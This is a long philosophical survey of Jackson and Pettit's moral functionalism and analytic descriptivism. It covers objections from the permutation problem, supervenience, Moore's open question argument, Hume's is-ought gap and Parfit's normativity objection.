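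This describes the debate accurately, but other metaethical views also predict it. A non-naturalist can treat considered moral judgements as evidence about what is right, much as physicists treat instrument readings as evidence about electrons, without supposing that the evidence defines the word "right". Expressivists can see both sides as trying to make their attitudes consistent. The views differ only on the last step. A non-naturalist has to allow that utilitarians might answer every possible objection and still be wrong, and it is hard to see what their mistake would then be. So the argument gives moral functionalism some support, though less than Jackson and Pettit suggest.

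Jackson and Pettit also consider the objection that moral words keep their meaning while people argue about the clauses of folk morality. Two people who disagree about whether intentional killing is always impermissible except in self-defence seem to mean the same thing by "impermissible", whoever is right. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meaning. They compare the word "poisonous", where people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous.

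The comparison helps Jackson and Pettit less than it seems to. Nobody thinks that "arsenic is poisonous" is part of the definition of "poisonous", but input clauses such as "killing is typically wrong" are supposed to be part of the definition of "wrong". Jackson and Pettit therefore need a way to distinguish the clauses that define a moral word from the verdicts that people merely reach by using it.

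### Mature folk morality

Ordinary moral beliefs are also too untidy to serve as a definition. If someone added "returning a lost wallet is wrong" to the four-clause theory, no properties could satisfy it, and nothing would be right or wrong. Real folk morality may contain less obvious conflicts, and Jackson and Pettit mention people's first reactions to trolley problems as an example. Many people would divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save five, and they struggle to find a general principle that supports both answers. Folk morality may also include attitudes that people ought to drop.

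For this reason the definition uses mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after debate and critical reflection. In passages that Robinson quotes, Jackson describes the process as reconciling the most compelling general principles with judgements about particular cases. The process does not have to finish, because Jackson means where people would end up "should we keep at it consistently and not become extinct too soon".

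Robinson doubts that this future theory can determine what people mean now. Moral debate might end for bad reasons, and the theory people finished with would then be a bogus version of mature folk morality. To rule this out, Jackson has to specify what counts as the right kind of critical reflection, including which methods people use, who takes part, and in what state of mind. Present speakers must also be committed to accepting its results, and this commitment must matter more to the meaning of their words than the moral views they already hold. Robinson gives the example of an author who writes in a preface that some claims in the book are surely false, without thereby withdrawing any of them. Similarly, someone may accept that reflection could change her mind about euthanasia without letting its results settle what she means by "wrong" today.

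Jackson himself observes that people settle moral arguments by appealing to beliefs that they already share. Someone decides to testify for Jones, for example, because failing to do so would betray a friend. Robinson thinks this goes against the idea that a future theory supplies the common ground. But people who argue about morality do usually regard a belief as worse if it would not survive further thought. This gives them some commitment to mature folk morality, although it may be too vague to select one definite theory. (Jackson's hope that everyone would converge on the same theory may also be false.)

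### The role and the property that fills it

The rightness role is the place that the clauses give to "right", and the filler is the property that satisfies them. Someone can know the role without knowing the filler, just as anyone who knows football can explain what a goalkeeper does without knowing who is in goal today.

This distinction affects what counts as analytic. In another passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson says one can know a priori that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role in mature folk morality. But it is an a posteriori matter which property that is. A utilitarian and a Kantian can therefore disagree about what makes acts right even though both fully understand the word "right".

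Functionalism in the philosophy of mind leaves open what kind of thing fills a role. Either a pattern of brain activity or an immaterial state could fill the role of pain, so functionalism alone does not imply that the mind is physical. A follower of Moore might hope that a non-natural property could likewise fill the role of rightness. Jackson and Pettit reply that their definition has already picked out the property that fills the place of "right" without using ethical words.

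The reply follows from the definition, but it may not trouble a Moorean much. The phrase "the object in the box" picks out an object without revealing what it is like. Similarly, a Moorean could grant that the definition identifies rightness by its role and still hold that only ethical words express its nature. The Moorean would then concede that rightness can be described, in the analytic descriptivists' sense, but much of the old disagreement about the nature of moral properties would remain.

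A property also does not have to fit every clause of mature folk morality exactly to count as rightness. Jackson and Pettit ask only for properties that fill the roles near enough, and they compare this to the discovery that atoms can be split. People had thought of atoms as indivisible, but physicists dropped that requirement instead of concluding that there were no atoms. Without this flexibility, a single mistaken clause would mean that nothing is right. A further question is how far a property can depart from the clauses and still count as rightness, which matters most if nothing fits them well.

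### When more than one set of properties fits

The method also runs into difficulty if too many properties fit. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith described one version, known as the permutation problem, in which the same properties may satisfy the clauses equally well when they are matched with different moral terms.

Colour words are a simple example. Orange lies between red and yellow, nothing is both red and yellow all over, and things of each colour look that colour in daylight. If we replace the colour words in this theory with variables, the properties of being red and being yellow can swap places and every claim will still be true, including that orange lies between them. The theory therefore doesn't determine which of the two properties is red.

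"Right" and "wrong" are not so easy to swap, because believing an act right and believing it wrong have opposite effects on people. Other moral words are more alike. Consider a theory that contains only these clauses:

- Just acts and kind acts are both, as a rule, good.
- An act can be just without being kind, and kind without being just.
- People who believe that an act is just tend to favour it, and so do people who believe that it is kind.

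Suppose dividing things equally fills the "just" place and comforting people in distress fills the "kind" place. If these two properties swap places, all three clauses are still true. By the Ramsey–Carnap–Lewis definition, an act is just if it has any property that can fill the "just" place as part of a set that satisfies the theory. Comforting a crying child would therefore be just, and dividing a cake equally would be kind.

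Input clauses, which tie the network of moral terms to acts that people can recognise without using moral words, can rule out such swaps. Suppose we add that dividing a cake equally among the children who baked it is just, and that comforting a crying child is kind. The swap now fails, because someone who comforts a crying child need not be dividing anything. A theory with many input clauses therefore allows few swaps.

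This reply works if the input clauses are part of the meaning of moral words. One could also anchor "red" by adding that ripe tomatoes are red, but people would still understand the word if tomatoes were blue. It seems harder to understand "kind" while denying that comforting a crying child is ever kind, so moral functionalists can reasonably say that moral words are better anchored than colour words. But people disagree about many input clauses, and each clause they give up leaves fewer to anchor moral words.

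Even when a theory has firm anchors, several similar properties may fit it. The four-clause theory had two input clauses, and increasing overall happiness, paired with reducing it, fitted the theory well. Doing what the people affected want, paired with doing what they do not want, fits it too. The owner wants the wallet back, nobody wants others to break promises to them for fun, no act is both wanted and unwanted on balance, and people tend to do what they believe others want. But the two pairs give different results for some acts. Suppose a man asks a visitor for a cigarette that will make him miserable later, and nobody else is affected. Giving it to him is what he wants, so the act has a property that can fill the "right" place. It also reduces overall happiness, so it has a property that can fill the "wrong" place. The definition would make the act both right and wrong, which clause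 3 excludes.

The definition can avoid this contradiction by requiring that exactly one set of properties satisfy the theory. But then, if two sets do, nothing is right or wrong. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's definition assumes this uniqueness. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some properties satisfy it, it may also be weak enough for several sets of properties to do so. Adding clauses would exclude some of these sets, but each new clause makes it less certain that anything satisfies the theory.

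The clauses everyone accepts may be weak. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls that in his earlier book he took it to be a conceptual truth that moral views have a content with vague limits. He thought the limits were too vague to favour either utilitarianism or deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. He now thinks that facts about the nature of agents favour deontology. But if his earlier view was correct, utilitarian and deontological properties could both satisfy what the meaning of "right" requires.

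Moral functionalists could accept some indeterminacy, as Jackson and Pettit are prepared to do. An act would then be definitely right if it had every property that fits the role of rightness in folk morality well enough, and there would be no fact about whether an act with only some of those properties was right. This is a sensible way to treat borderline cases, but it is less satisfactory if the indeterminate cases include whether to punish an innocent man to prevent a riot, because people most want moral theory to settle cases like that.

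Another possibility is Lewis's suggestion that some properties are "reference magnets". When several properties fit what people say, a word refers to the one that marks the deeper division in reality. That would explain why "green" refers to being green and not to being green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards. Smith is tempted by the idea that moral words refer to basic features of the world in this way, but he does not commit himself to it. Adopting it would change moral functionalism considerably, because a moral word's role would no longer be enough to settle which property it stands for. The theory would also need an account of which properties mark the deeper divisions.

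### Hatzimoysis's objections

In *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, the philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis thinks that Jackson has trouble with folk morality at every stage of its development. He first supposes that mature folk morality identifies rightness with maximising expected pleasure. Someone today might instead say that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies, which most people would understand but think wrong. Hatzimoysis argues that if "right" is linked to maximising expected pleasure by its meaning, this speaker is misusing the word. Much present-day moral talk would then be conceptually confused, and he even calls it meaningless.

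"Meaningless" is too strong, because everyone understands a wrong answer to Jackson's long addition even though it contradicts what the numerals mean. The speaker may also accept most of the clauses that define the role of "right" and have a false belief about which property fills it. The objection is more serious when someone has thought carefully and still rejects many of the input clauses. Jackson's definition may make it hard to avoid concluding that she has changed the subject, when she seems to be disagreeing about the same one.

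Hatzimoysis also thinks that Jackson has to choose between improving moral language and describing what people mean now, and suspects that he wants to do both. If the definition is meant to improve moral language, counterexamples from ordinary usage don't refute it, because improving a language involves changing it. But an account of what people mean now has to fit their sense that "right" and a description in terms of pleasure differ in meaning.

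Jackson and Pettit have since described another way to arrive at their definition, which partly answers this. They draw a comparison with money, which we can define without using the word by asking what something must be like to have developed as money did and to do what money does in exchange. Moral words help communities settle competing claims by picking out properties that people can recognise, reason about and promote. These three requirements correspond to the input, internal role and output clauses. A definition based on what moral words do for people can correct some of their moral beliefs without changing the subject, just as an economist can correct popular beliefs about money. It is still unclear how many corrections this allows.

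Another objection concerns the word "mature". Jackson describes mature folk morality as the result of critical reflection, and Hatzimoysis asks what makes reflection critical, or a debate open and fair. If these words are normative, Jackson is "trying to bake his reductionist cake with normative ingredients". If critical reflection simply means reflection that leads to the moral truth, the account is correct but uninformative.

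Jackson could reply that the definition contains only the clauses themselves, written out in full, and that "mature" just helps us to find them. This reply would work if anyone had the clauses, but until someone does, speakers can refer to them only as the ones that would survive critical reflection. Jackson himself mentions mature folk morality when he states what one can know a priori. He therefore needs to describe good reflection in non-evaluative terms, perhaps by mentioning only consistency, factual knowledge and the time spent thinking. It is doubtful whether such a description would exclude every bogus ending to moral debate.

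Hatzimoysis also objects that Jackson defines moral truth by consensus, whereas a realist should hold that the truth doesn't depend on what people think. This seems to confuse what "right" means with which acts are right. Consensus determines which role "right" stands for, much as agreement among speakers determines what "house" means. Once the role is fixed, whether an act has the property that fills it usually doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the act.

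Hatzimoysis's last objection to mature folk morality again concerns weak theories. To allow for moral disagreement, Jackson could restrict the definition to clauses that belong to every moral system. Hatzimoysis suspects that only trivial ones would be left, such as "the just person does the morally right thing". These are all internal role clauses, so once variables replace "just" and "right", almost no description remains and a great many sets of properties will fit. Jackson and Pettit need a core of clauses that picks out one set of properties and that people with opposed moral views can share, but nobody has written one down. Jackson has a separate argument that some purely descriptive account of rightness must exist, whether or not anyone can produce the clauses.

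## The argument from supervenience to descriptive properties

Jackson's argument starts from supervenience, the principle that there is no moral difference without a descriptive difference. Almost everyone in metaethics accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the principle with the case of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that another manager could take the same amount in the same way, from people who trusted him just as much and with all the same consequences, and yet act rightly.

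Jackson states the principle in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, down to the number of stars in the galaxy. His version is known as global supervenience:

*If two possible worlds are exactly alike in every descriptive respect, they are exactly alike in every moral respect.*

### Building a descriptive equivalent

Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, a set of seminar notes, quotes the argument that Jackson builds on this principle. For any moral sentence E, it goes as follows:

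1. Collect all the possible worlds in which E is true.
2. Describe each of these worlds completely, using only descriptive words. Call the descriptions D1, D2 and so on.
3. Join the descriptions with "or" to make one long sentence, D. It contains only descriptive words.
4. If E is true in a world, that world is in the collection, so one of the descriptions fits it and D is true there too.
5. If D is true in a world, one of the descriptions fits that world. It is then descriptively just like a world in which E is true, so by supervenience E is true in it as well.

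D and E are therefore true in exactly the same worlds. For a small example, imagine that each world contains a single act, by Ann, and that worlds can differ descriptively in only two ways: whether her act breaks a promise and whether it hurts someone. Let E be "Ann acts wrongly", and suppose it is true in three of the four possible worlds:

| World | Does the act break a promise? | Does it hurt someone? | Does Ann act wrongly? |
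|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| w3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| w4 | No | No | No |

D is then "Ann's act breaks a promise and hurts someone, or it breaks a promise and hurts nobody, or it breaks no promise and hurts someone". Like E, it is true in w1, w2 and w3 and false in w4. One can shorten it to "Ann's act breaks a promise or hurts someone".

Without supervenience, step 5 would fail. Suppose there were a fifth world in which Ann broke no promise and hurt nobody but still acted wrongly. D would have to include a description of that world, and the same description fits w4, where E is false.

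The method works whichever verdicts are correct. Someone who thinks that harmless promise-breaking is fine would leave w2 out of the collection and end up with a different D. Brandom notes that Blackburn accepts the reasoning but treats the conclusion as a reason to reject cognitivism.

### From worlds to acts

Jackson thinks the same reasoning applies to predicates, so that some descriptive predicate is true of all and only the right acts in every possible world. Williamson objects that this needs a stronger principle than global supervenience, the one Jackson cites. In a perfectly symmetrical world, two people at opposite ends might tell exactly similar lies in exactly similar surroundings. Global supervenience allows one lie to be wrong and the other innocent, as long as every world descriptively like this one has the same moral pattern. But the two lies satisfy all the same general descriptions,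 so no such description could pick out only the wrong one.

Strong supervenience excludes this case. It is the principle that any two possible acts are morally alike if they are alike in every descriptive respect, including how they relate to everything else. In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen therefore restates Jackson's argument using acts instead of worlds. He supposes that someone has described every possible right act completely and joined the descriptions with "or". The resulting predicate is true of every possible right act and of nothing else.

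Williamson accepts that the conclusion follows from stronger principles of this kind, but he finds them more dubious than Jackson's. They do not seem much more dubious. Anyone who can believe, in the bank manager case, that one of the two symmetrical lies is wrong and the other innocent has probably given up the idea that made supervenience attractive. Jackson may not even need to change his principle, since *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* argues that the global and strong versions are equivalent for a large class of properties. Williamson has found a gap in Jackson's argument, but Jackson can easily repair it.

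### One property or two?

"Right" and the long descriptive predicate, D*, are necessarily coextensive, meaning they are true of the same things in every possible world. To conclude that rightness is a descriptive property, Jackson also needs the principle that necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property. Most of his critics reject this principle.

Their standard counterexample comes from geometry. A closed straight-sided figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides, but being triangular (having three angles) seems different from being trilateral (having three sides). Jackson replies that these are two concepts of one property. The philosopher Bart Streumer agrees in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017). He thinks of properties as ways objects can be. Anyone who counts two properties here has to stop adding properties somewhere, and he asks why they would not also count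 one ascribed by "a closed figure with six half-sides and six half-angles".

Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, agrees that it has to stop, but not that it has to stop at a single property. He improves on one of Parfit's examples, which contrasted being the only even prime number with being the positive square root of four. Streumer had replied that both phrases simply identify the number two, so both predicates ascribe the property of being that number. Moberger changes the predicates to "is an even prime number" and "is a positive square root of four", which don't look like ways of naming a number. Both are still true only of the number two, and they still seem to describe different aspects of it, since only the second concerns its relation to four.

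Streumer suspects that people who see two properties here are confusing properties with concepts. They may be, but Moberger points out that this claim needs independent evidence. Error theorists, for example, claim that people project their emotions onto the world when they call something wrong, and they support this with an evolutionary explanation of why people would do so whether or not anything was wrong. Streumer offers no comparable explanation in the case of the number two.

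Suikkanen proposes to settle the matter with Leibniz's law, by which things are identical only if they share all their properties. Properties can themselves have properties, as redness has the property of being a colour. So if rightness had a property that the property ascribed by D* lacked, the two would be distinct. Jackson's defenders could reply that necessarily coextensive properties never differ in this way. They might appeal to an austere form of nominalism, on which only particular objects fundamentally exist and all talk of properties is really about those objects. But that theory is controversial, and without some such support Jackson's principle comes close to assuming that non-naturalists are wrong.

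The conclusion can also be defended without appealing to predicates. *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism* (2011) observes that Jackson's argument begins and ends with claims about the world but relies on claims about language in between. It argues instead that, given supervenience, a moral property that was not descriptive would not be needed to distinguish one possibility from another, and that no property is redundant in this way. This is neater, but being trilateral seems just as redundant once we know which figures are triangular, so anyone persuaded by the geometrical example will object here too.

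By 2017, Jackson was describing the reason for identifying the properties as "strong but not apodictic" (quoted in Stratton-Lake 2018, *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*). Even "strong" may be an overstatement, because coextension gives people who already find non-natural properties extravagant a good reason to do without them, but gives others a much weaker one.

Streumer needs more certainty than this because he draws a more radical conclusion from the principle. He argues that any normative properties would have to be descriptive but could not be, so there are none. Stratton-Lake thinks that anyone who knows that rape is wrong should give up a disputed principle about properties rather than accept this conclusion.

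### A list without a pattern

D was short because Ann's example had only four worlds, but the real D* would be infinitely long. Brandom points out that if particles can occupy any position in continuous space, there are too many possible worlds to list even in an infinite sequence. Jackson allows that the "or" sentence may belong to an infinitary language, which permits infinitely long sentences. Brandom wonders what a language of the required size would look like. No human speaker could understand D*, so it can hardly be what anyone means by "right". This objection applies to D* as an account of meaning, but a property could exist even if nobody could describe it.

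Stratton-Lake raises a different problem. Even if "right" and D* ascribe one property, knowing this would not show us what the property is like, just as learning that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name one planet did not show people what the planet is like. For that, we would have to find out how right acts resemble each other. They might have nothing in common that can be stated in descriptive terms, in which case philosophers call rightness "shapeless". Stratton-Lake thinks a shapeless property would not be descriptive even if a descriptive predicate happened to cover all its instances. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, also opposes Jackson's argument, and requires that the instances of a property of some kind have something in common that is visible at the level of that kind.

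One reply is to insist on the definition of "descriptive". For Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, a property is descriptive if and only if a descriptive predicate can ascribe it non-accidentally, that is, in every context where the predicate keeps its meaning. On this definition, the instances of a descriptive property need not share a pattern. Analytic descriptivists also define "descriptive" in terms of words, so shapelessness does not refute them. But it makes their conclusion less interesting, because a follower of Moore can concede it while giving up very little, as with the definition by roles.

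Jackson and Pettit's account of how children learn moral words suggests a better reply. Children see a limited number of examples and then classify new acts. They could hardly do this if right acts followed no pattern. A non-naturalist can answer that the pattern is a moral one, but she then has to explain how children learn it from examples when their parents can point only to the examples' descriptive features.

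Streumer also has an argument that does not need an endless list. If utilitarianism were true, "maximises happiness" would be a short descriptive predicate that was true of all and only right acts, and it would ascribe rightness by the principle about coextensive predicates. Streumer thinks that the nature of normative properties cannot depend on which normative theory is correct, so he concludes that they are descriptive whichever theory is true. This argument avoids shapelessness, but it still relies on the principle about coextensive predicates, and non-naturalists will deny that rightness would be the same property as maximising happiness even if utilitarianism were true.

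### From a property to a meaning

Even if rightness is a descriptive property, "right" may not have a descriptive meaning, just as water is H2O but "water" does not mean "H2O". Synthetic naturalists can therefore accept everything in Jackson's argument up to this point.

Suppose one person thinks Ann acts wrongly in w2, where she breaks a promise and hurts nobody, and another disagrees. Both accept supervenience and understand the word "wrong". The argument implies that some list of the worlds where Ann acts wrongly is correct, but they cannot use the argument to find out which one, because they would have to know where she acts wrongly before they could compile the list.

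As Robinson notes, Jackson's premise is that supervenience is a priori as well as necessary. If the premise is correct, people can know a priori that the descriptive facts settle which acts are right. It doesn't follow that they can work out a priori how, as the indifferent agent was supposed to be able to do. So the argument from supervenience makes a good case for a descriptive equivalent of "right" and a weaker one for a descriptive property, but it gives analytic descriptivists very little support for their claim about meaning. For that they have to rely on the definition by roles in folk morality.

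### Sturgeon's doubts about the starting point

Nicholas Sturgeon questioned whether philosophers who accept supervenience all accept the same thing. They agree that moral facts cannot vary on their own, but they disagree about which other facts have to vary with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for each of the usual answers:

- Natural facts: if gods are possible, two situations might be alike in all natural respects and still differ morally because of what the gods did to each other.
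- Non-moral facts: if goodness simply is pleasantness, then pleasantness is a moral property, and two situations that differed only in how pleasant they were would differ in a moral respect alone.
- All facts whatever: there is then obviously no moral difference without some difference, but this is trivial.
- Facts that people can state in descriptive words, which is Jackson's answer: human languages may be too limited to express every difference that matters morally.

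Ridge, in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, responds to Sturgeon by formulating the thesis more carefully, so that the moral supervenes on whatever is either non-moral or descriptive. This deals with the case of goodness and pleasantness, because pleasantness is descriptive even if it is also moral. Jackson could likewise answer the worry about human languages by allowing richer ones, as he already does by allowing infinitely long sentences.

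Jackson would still have to say which words count as descriptive, and Brandom shows that this is difficult. If "true" and reports of belief are descriptive, then "Ann believes that killing is wrong, and her belief is true" is a descriptive sentence, and descriptivism becomes too easy to establish. Jackson leaves out any word that seems suspect. But if he leaves out words for what is possible or necessary, the remaining vocabulary may be too limited even for physics, and it is then doubtful that moral facts supervene on what it can express. These difficulties show that the agreement about supervenience is less precise than Jackson's statement of it suggests, though they don't make it any easier to believe that the second bank manager acted rightly.

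### Who can explain supervenience?

Moral supervenience is unusual because it is necessary and, apparently, knowable a priori. Jackson and Pettit contrast it with the claim that mental facts supervene on physical ones, which many philosophers of mind reject and which nobody could know a priori. They think moral functionalism explains the difference. Their definition of "right" contains no moral words, so the descriptive facts about a world entail which acts in it are right, and anyone who understands the definition can see this. So two acts that are descriptively alike either both satisfy the definition or both fail to.

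Any naturalist who identifies rightness with a descriptive property can explain why supervenience is necessary, because a property cannot vary independently of itself. Only analytic descriptivism also explains why people can know a priori that supervenience holds. This is an advantage, provided the definition is correct.

Non-naturalists have a harder task. Suikkanen illustrates their view by imagining that God creates a world with all its natural properties and then rests. On their view, nothing in that world is right or wrong until God adds the moral properties and the laws that tie them to the natural ones. It is then puzzling why God could not have tied them differently, or not at all.

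Some non-naturalists answer that necessary connections between distinct properties are common. For instance, nothing could be a circle without having a diameter. Moberger allows that such connections may be mysterious, but not in a way that should make anyone doubt they are possible. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because what a circle is makes it easy to see why it must have a diameter. Russ Shafer-Landau offers a fuller explanation, on which natural facts constitute each instance of a moral property. Ridge argues that this still does not explain supervenience. *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience* (2017) discusses explanations that appeal to the essence of a property, or what it is to be that property. Being unmarried, for example, is part of what it is to be a bachelor.

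Others hold that basic moral laws are necessary only in a weaker sense, as laws of nature are, which leaves less to explain. If so, some possible worlds have different moral laws, and Jackson's argument fails at step 5. The drawback is that an embezzlement exactly like the bank manager's, in a world descriptively identical to his, could have been right. In *Standing up for supervenience* (2023), Streumer argues that denying supervenience has consequences that are much harder to believe than the denial of key premises in the recent challenges to it.

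## The open question and the missing "ought"

Moore could accept that good things are good because of their natural properties, but he denied that goodness is itself a natural property and thought that nobody could define "good". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that whatever definition is offered, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used a version of this argument in passing, but Moore made it central to his theory. The same reasoning applies to "right" and "wrong", so if it works, analytic descriptivism is false.

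### Moore's argument

One of Moore's examples is the definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire". Suppose a man wishes he wanted to exercise. By this definition exercise is good, at least for him, but he can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire exercise. If the definition were correct, he would be asking whether he desires to desire to desire to desire exercise. Moore thought it obvious that nobody who asks the simple question has anything so complicated in mind. People can raise the same doubt about more elaborate definitions, such as what someone would want if she knew more and had longer to think. By contrast, anyone who wonders whether an unmarried man is a bachelor does not understand the words.

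Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, sets the argument out in numbered steps. With one intermediate conclusion added, it runs as follows, where N is any description in natural terms:

1. Someone who understands the words can always sensibly doubt whether things that are N are good.
2. If "N" gave the meaning of "good", nobody who understood the words could sensibly doubt this.
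3. So no natural description gives the meaning of "good".
4. If "N" does not give the meaning of "good", being N and being good are different properties.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Step 3 is already enough to refute analytic descriptivism, so its defenders have to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

William Frankena objected in 1939 that premise 1 assumes what Moore needed to prove. Whether N things are good is an open question only if N is not the correct definition of "good", and Moore had tested only a few definitions. Stephen Finlay, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers the argument that the remaining definitions will probably fail because so many already have. If "good" has one correct definition, he says, all the others should fail, so we should expect a long list of failures anyway. He is right about each individual failure, but a century of searching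 without an agreed success is still some evidence that there is no correct definition.

Premise 2 matters more. It amounts to the claim that a correct analysis must look trivial to anyone who understands the words, and without it even a permanently open question would prove nothing about meaning.

### The paradox of analysis

That claim causes problems for analyses of any concept, not just moral ones. If an analysis is correct, its two sides mean the same thing, so it seems that nobody who understands them could learn anything from it. Every analysis would then be either trivial or false. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis, and Michael Smith thinks Moore's argument is just one instance of it.

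The usual response is to distinguish between being able to use a concept and being able to define it. Many philosophers once thought, for example, that to know something is to believe it truly and with good reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier convinced most of them otherwise with cases similar to this one. A woman looks at a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people deny that she knows what time it is. They understand "know" well enough to reject the old definition, but hardly any of them could supply a better one. If somebody found the right definition, other philosophers could sensibly doubt it while they tested it against more cases.

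Grammar is another example. English speakers say "a lovely old green car" but not "a green old lovely car", and most of them could not state the rule they are following. This example is less exact, because "grammatical" does not *mean* "puts opinion before age and age before colour". It shows only that people can reliably follow a rule that would surprise them if they saw it written down.

So premise 2 is false. Moore's appeal to what people have in mind fails for a similar reason. Someone can wonder whether two people are second cousins without thinking about great-grandparents, even though being second cousins means sharing great-grandparents.

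Moore also had a narrow idea of definition. As Brooks explains, he thought that analysing a horse meant listing its parts, such as four legs, a head and a heart, and saying how they fit together. Goodness, like yellow, seemed to him to have no parts. But a definition by role identifies a property by its connections with other things, and even a property with no parts can have those.

A weaker version of premise 2 is more plausible. Doubts about a correct definition of "right" should fade, at least for someone who grasps the whole definition and has tried it on every case she can think of. Similarly, someone who doubts the result of Jackson's long addition can check it until the doubt goes away. If doubts about the definition never faded, that would be evidence against it. Nobody can run this test on moral functionalism yet, because nobody has written out the clauses of mature folk morality.

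Moral functionalists, however, predict many of the open questions that impressed Moore. On their view, someone who wonders whether acts that maximise happiness are right is wondering which property fills the role. The closed question should be whether an act is right if it has the property that fills the "right" place in mature folk morality. This is less open than Moore's question about pleasure, but it isn't silly like the one about bachelors, because someone who suspects that moral debate will end badly could reasonably ask it. That counts a little against Jackson's definition but hardly at all against the possibility of some other definition.

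### Water and H2O

Synthetic naturalists can accept everything up to step 3 and reject premise 4. David Brink calls the assumption behind this premise the "Semantic Test for Properties", and the case of water and H2O seems to be a clear counterexample to it. Goodness might likewise be a natural property even if all of Moore's questions stayed open forever.

This reply is simple and effective, but Jackson and Pettit cannot use it because they would have to concede step 3. The comparison with water does not support a claim about what "right" means.

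They can still use part of the example. Finlay (2017), in *Defining Normativity*, notes that chemists who disagreed about the composition of water could agree that it flows in rivers, fills the oceans and falls as rain. Jackson thinks that people know something like this by understanding the word "water", and that chemists then found out what fits the description. If he is right, anyone who learned that the stuff in the rivers is H2O could conclude that water is H2O without further experiment. Moral functionalism likewise holds that the meaning of a moral term gives us a role, and that we have to investigate to find out what fills it.

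Synthetic naturalists then need to explain what connected "right" with one property rather than another before anyone had investigated the matter. If they appeal to a description that speakers already associate with the word, their view becomes very close to Jackson's. Many instead appeal to what causes people to use the word as they do.

### Hume's missing premise

An older objection concerns reasoning more than definition. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then, without warning, start making claims about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how "ought" could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Consider this short argument:

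- Ann promised to meet Bob.
- Ann stayed at home for fun.
- So Ann acted wrongly.

No rule of logic leads from the first two lines to the third, because "wrongly" appears only in the third. But the same is true of almost any new word. Logic alone does not lead from "Tom is an unmarried man" to "Tom is a bachelor." The logician A. N. Prior pointed out a few odd exceptions in 1960. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, though nobody could learn from this how to treat New Zealanders.

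The argument about Tom becomes valid if we add that all unmarried men are bachelors. Since this extra premise is true by definition, it tells us nothing new about Tom. The facts about him had already settled that he is a bachelor. If Jackson and Pettit are right, a definition of "wrong" can do the same for Ann:

1. Ann's act reduced overall happiness.
2. Reducing overall happiness is the property that fills the "wrong" place in mature folk morality.
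3. An act is wrong if it has the property that fills the "wrong" place in mature folk morality.
4. So Ann's act was wrong.

This argument is valid. Line 1 is an ordinary factual claim, and line 2 comes from comparing a property with a list of clauses. Line 2 may well be false, but the argument would work equally well with any other property that fits the clauses. Line 3 connects the factual claims with the moral one, and it is true by definition if moral functionalism is correct. The descriptive facts in lines 1 and 2 would then guarantee that Ann acted wrongly, without any further moral fact.

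Hume was right that the argument is incomplete without a premise like line 3, but he did not show that such a premise could not be true by definition. His complaint does mean that anyone who claims to get an "ought" from an "is" must produce the connecting premise, and Jackson and Pettit have produced only its general form. Until they or others supply the clauses, nobody can use line 3 to settle a hard case.

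Jackson also objects to describing the gap as one between "is" and "ought". In 1891 Sidgwick, J. H. Muirhead, G. F. Stout and Samuel Alexander debated whether that distinction is ultimate. The Aristotelian Society reprinted their debate in *Methods in Ethics* (2015), with a commentary by Jackson. He points out that for a cognitivist what ought to be is part of what is. Someone who calls murder wrong makes a claim about murder, just as she does when she says that murder is on the increase. So the contrast is between what we can convey without ethical words and what we convey with them. Philosophers have to find out how the two are related, and a cognitivist can't assume that different words stand for different facts.

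### The normativity objection

Parfit thought that the facts were different too. In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) illustrates his view of what makes a fact normative by retelling a story about Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that when people say something matters, they are expressing concern about it. Since the guest was obviously concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit objected that Hare had never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter. He thought there was a use of "matters" that Hare did not understand.

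Parfit's complaint about naturalists is similar. In one of his examples, someone can escape from a burning hotel only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save her life, and a normative fact that she ought to jump. Parfit thought these two kinds of fact were so different that nobody could discover they were the same, just as nobody could discover that a river was a sonnet. This normativity objection doesn't depend on what speakers find trivial, so the paradox of analysis doesn't weaken it. It also applies to synthetic naturalists. Water and H2O are both substances, but Parfit thought a natural fact was the wrong kind of thing to be a normative fact.

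The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the objection by contrasting what matters with the facts that scientists study, such as the physical structure of the universe. This version of the objection is weaker against Jackson and Pettit, who claim only that people could specify wrongness without moral words. "She broke her promise because it amused her to see him wait" contains no moral words, and it seems much closer to a moral criticism than anything in physics. Parfit would still have insisted that the fact that she did this is different from the fact that she ought not to have done it.

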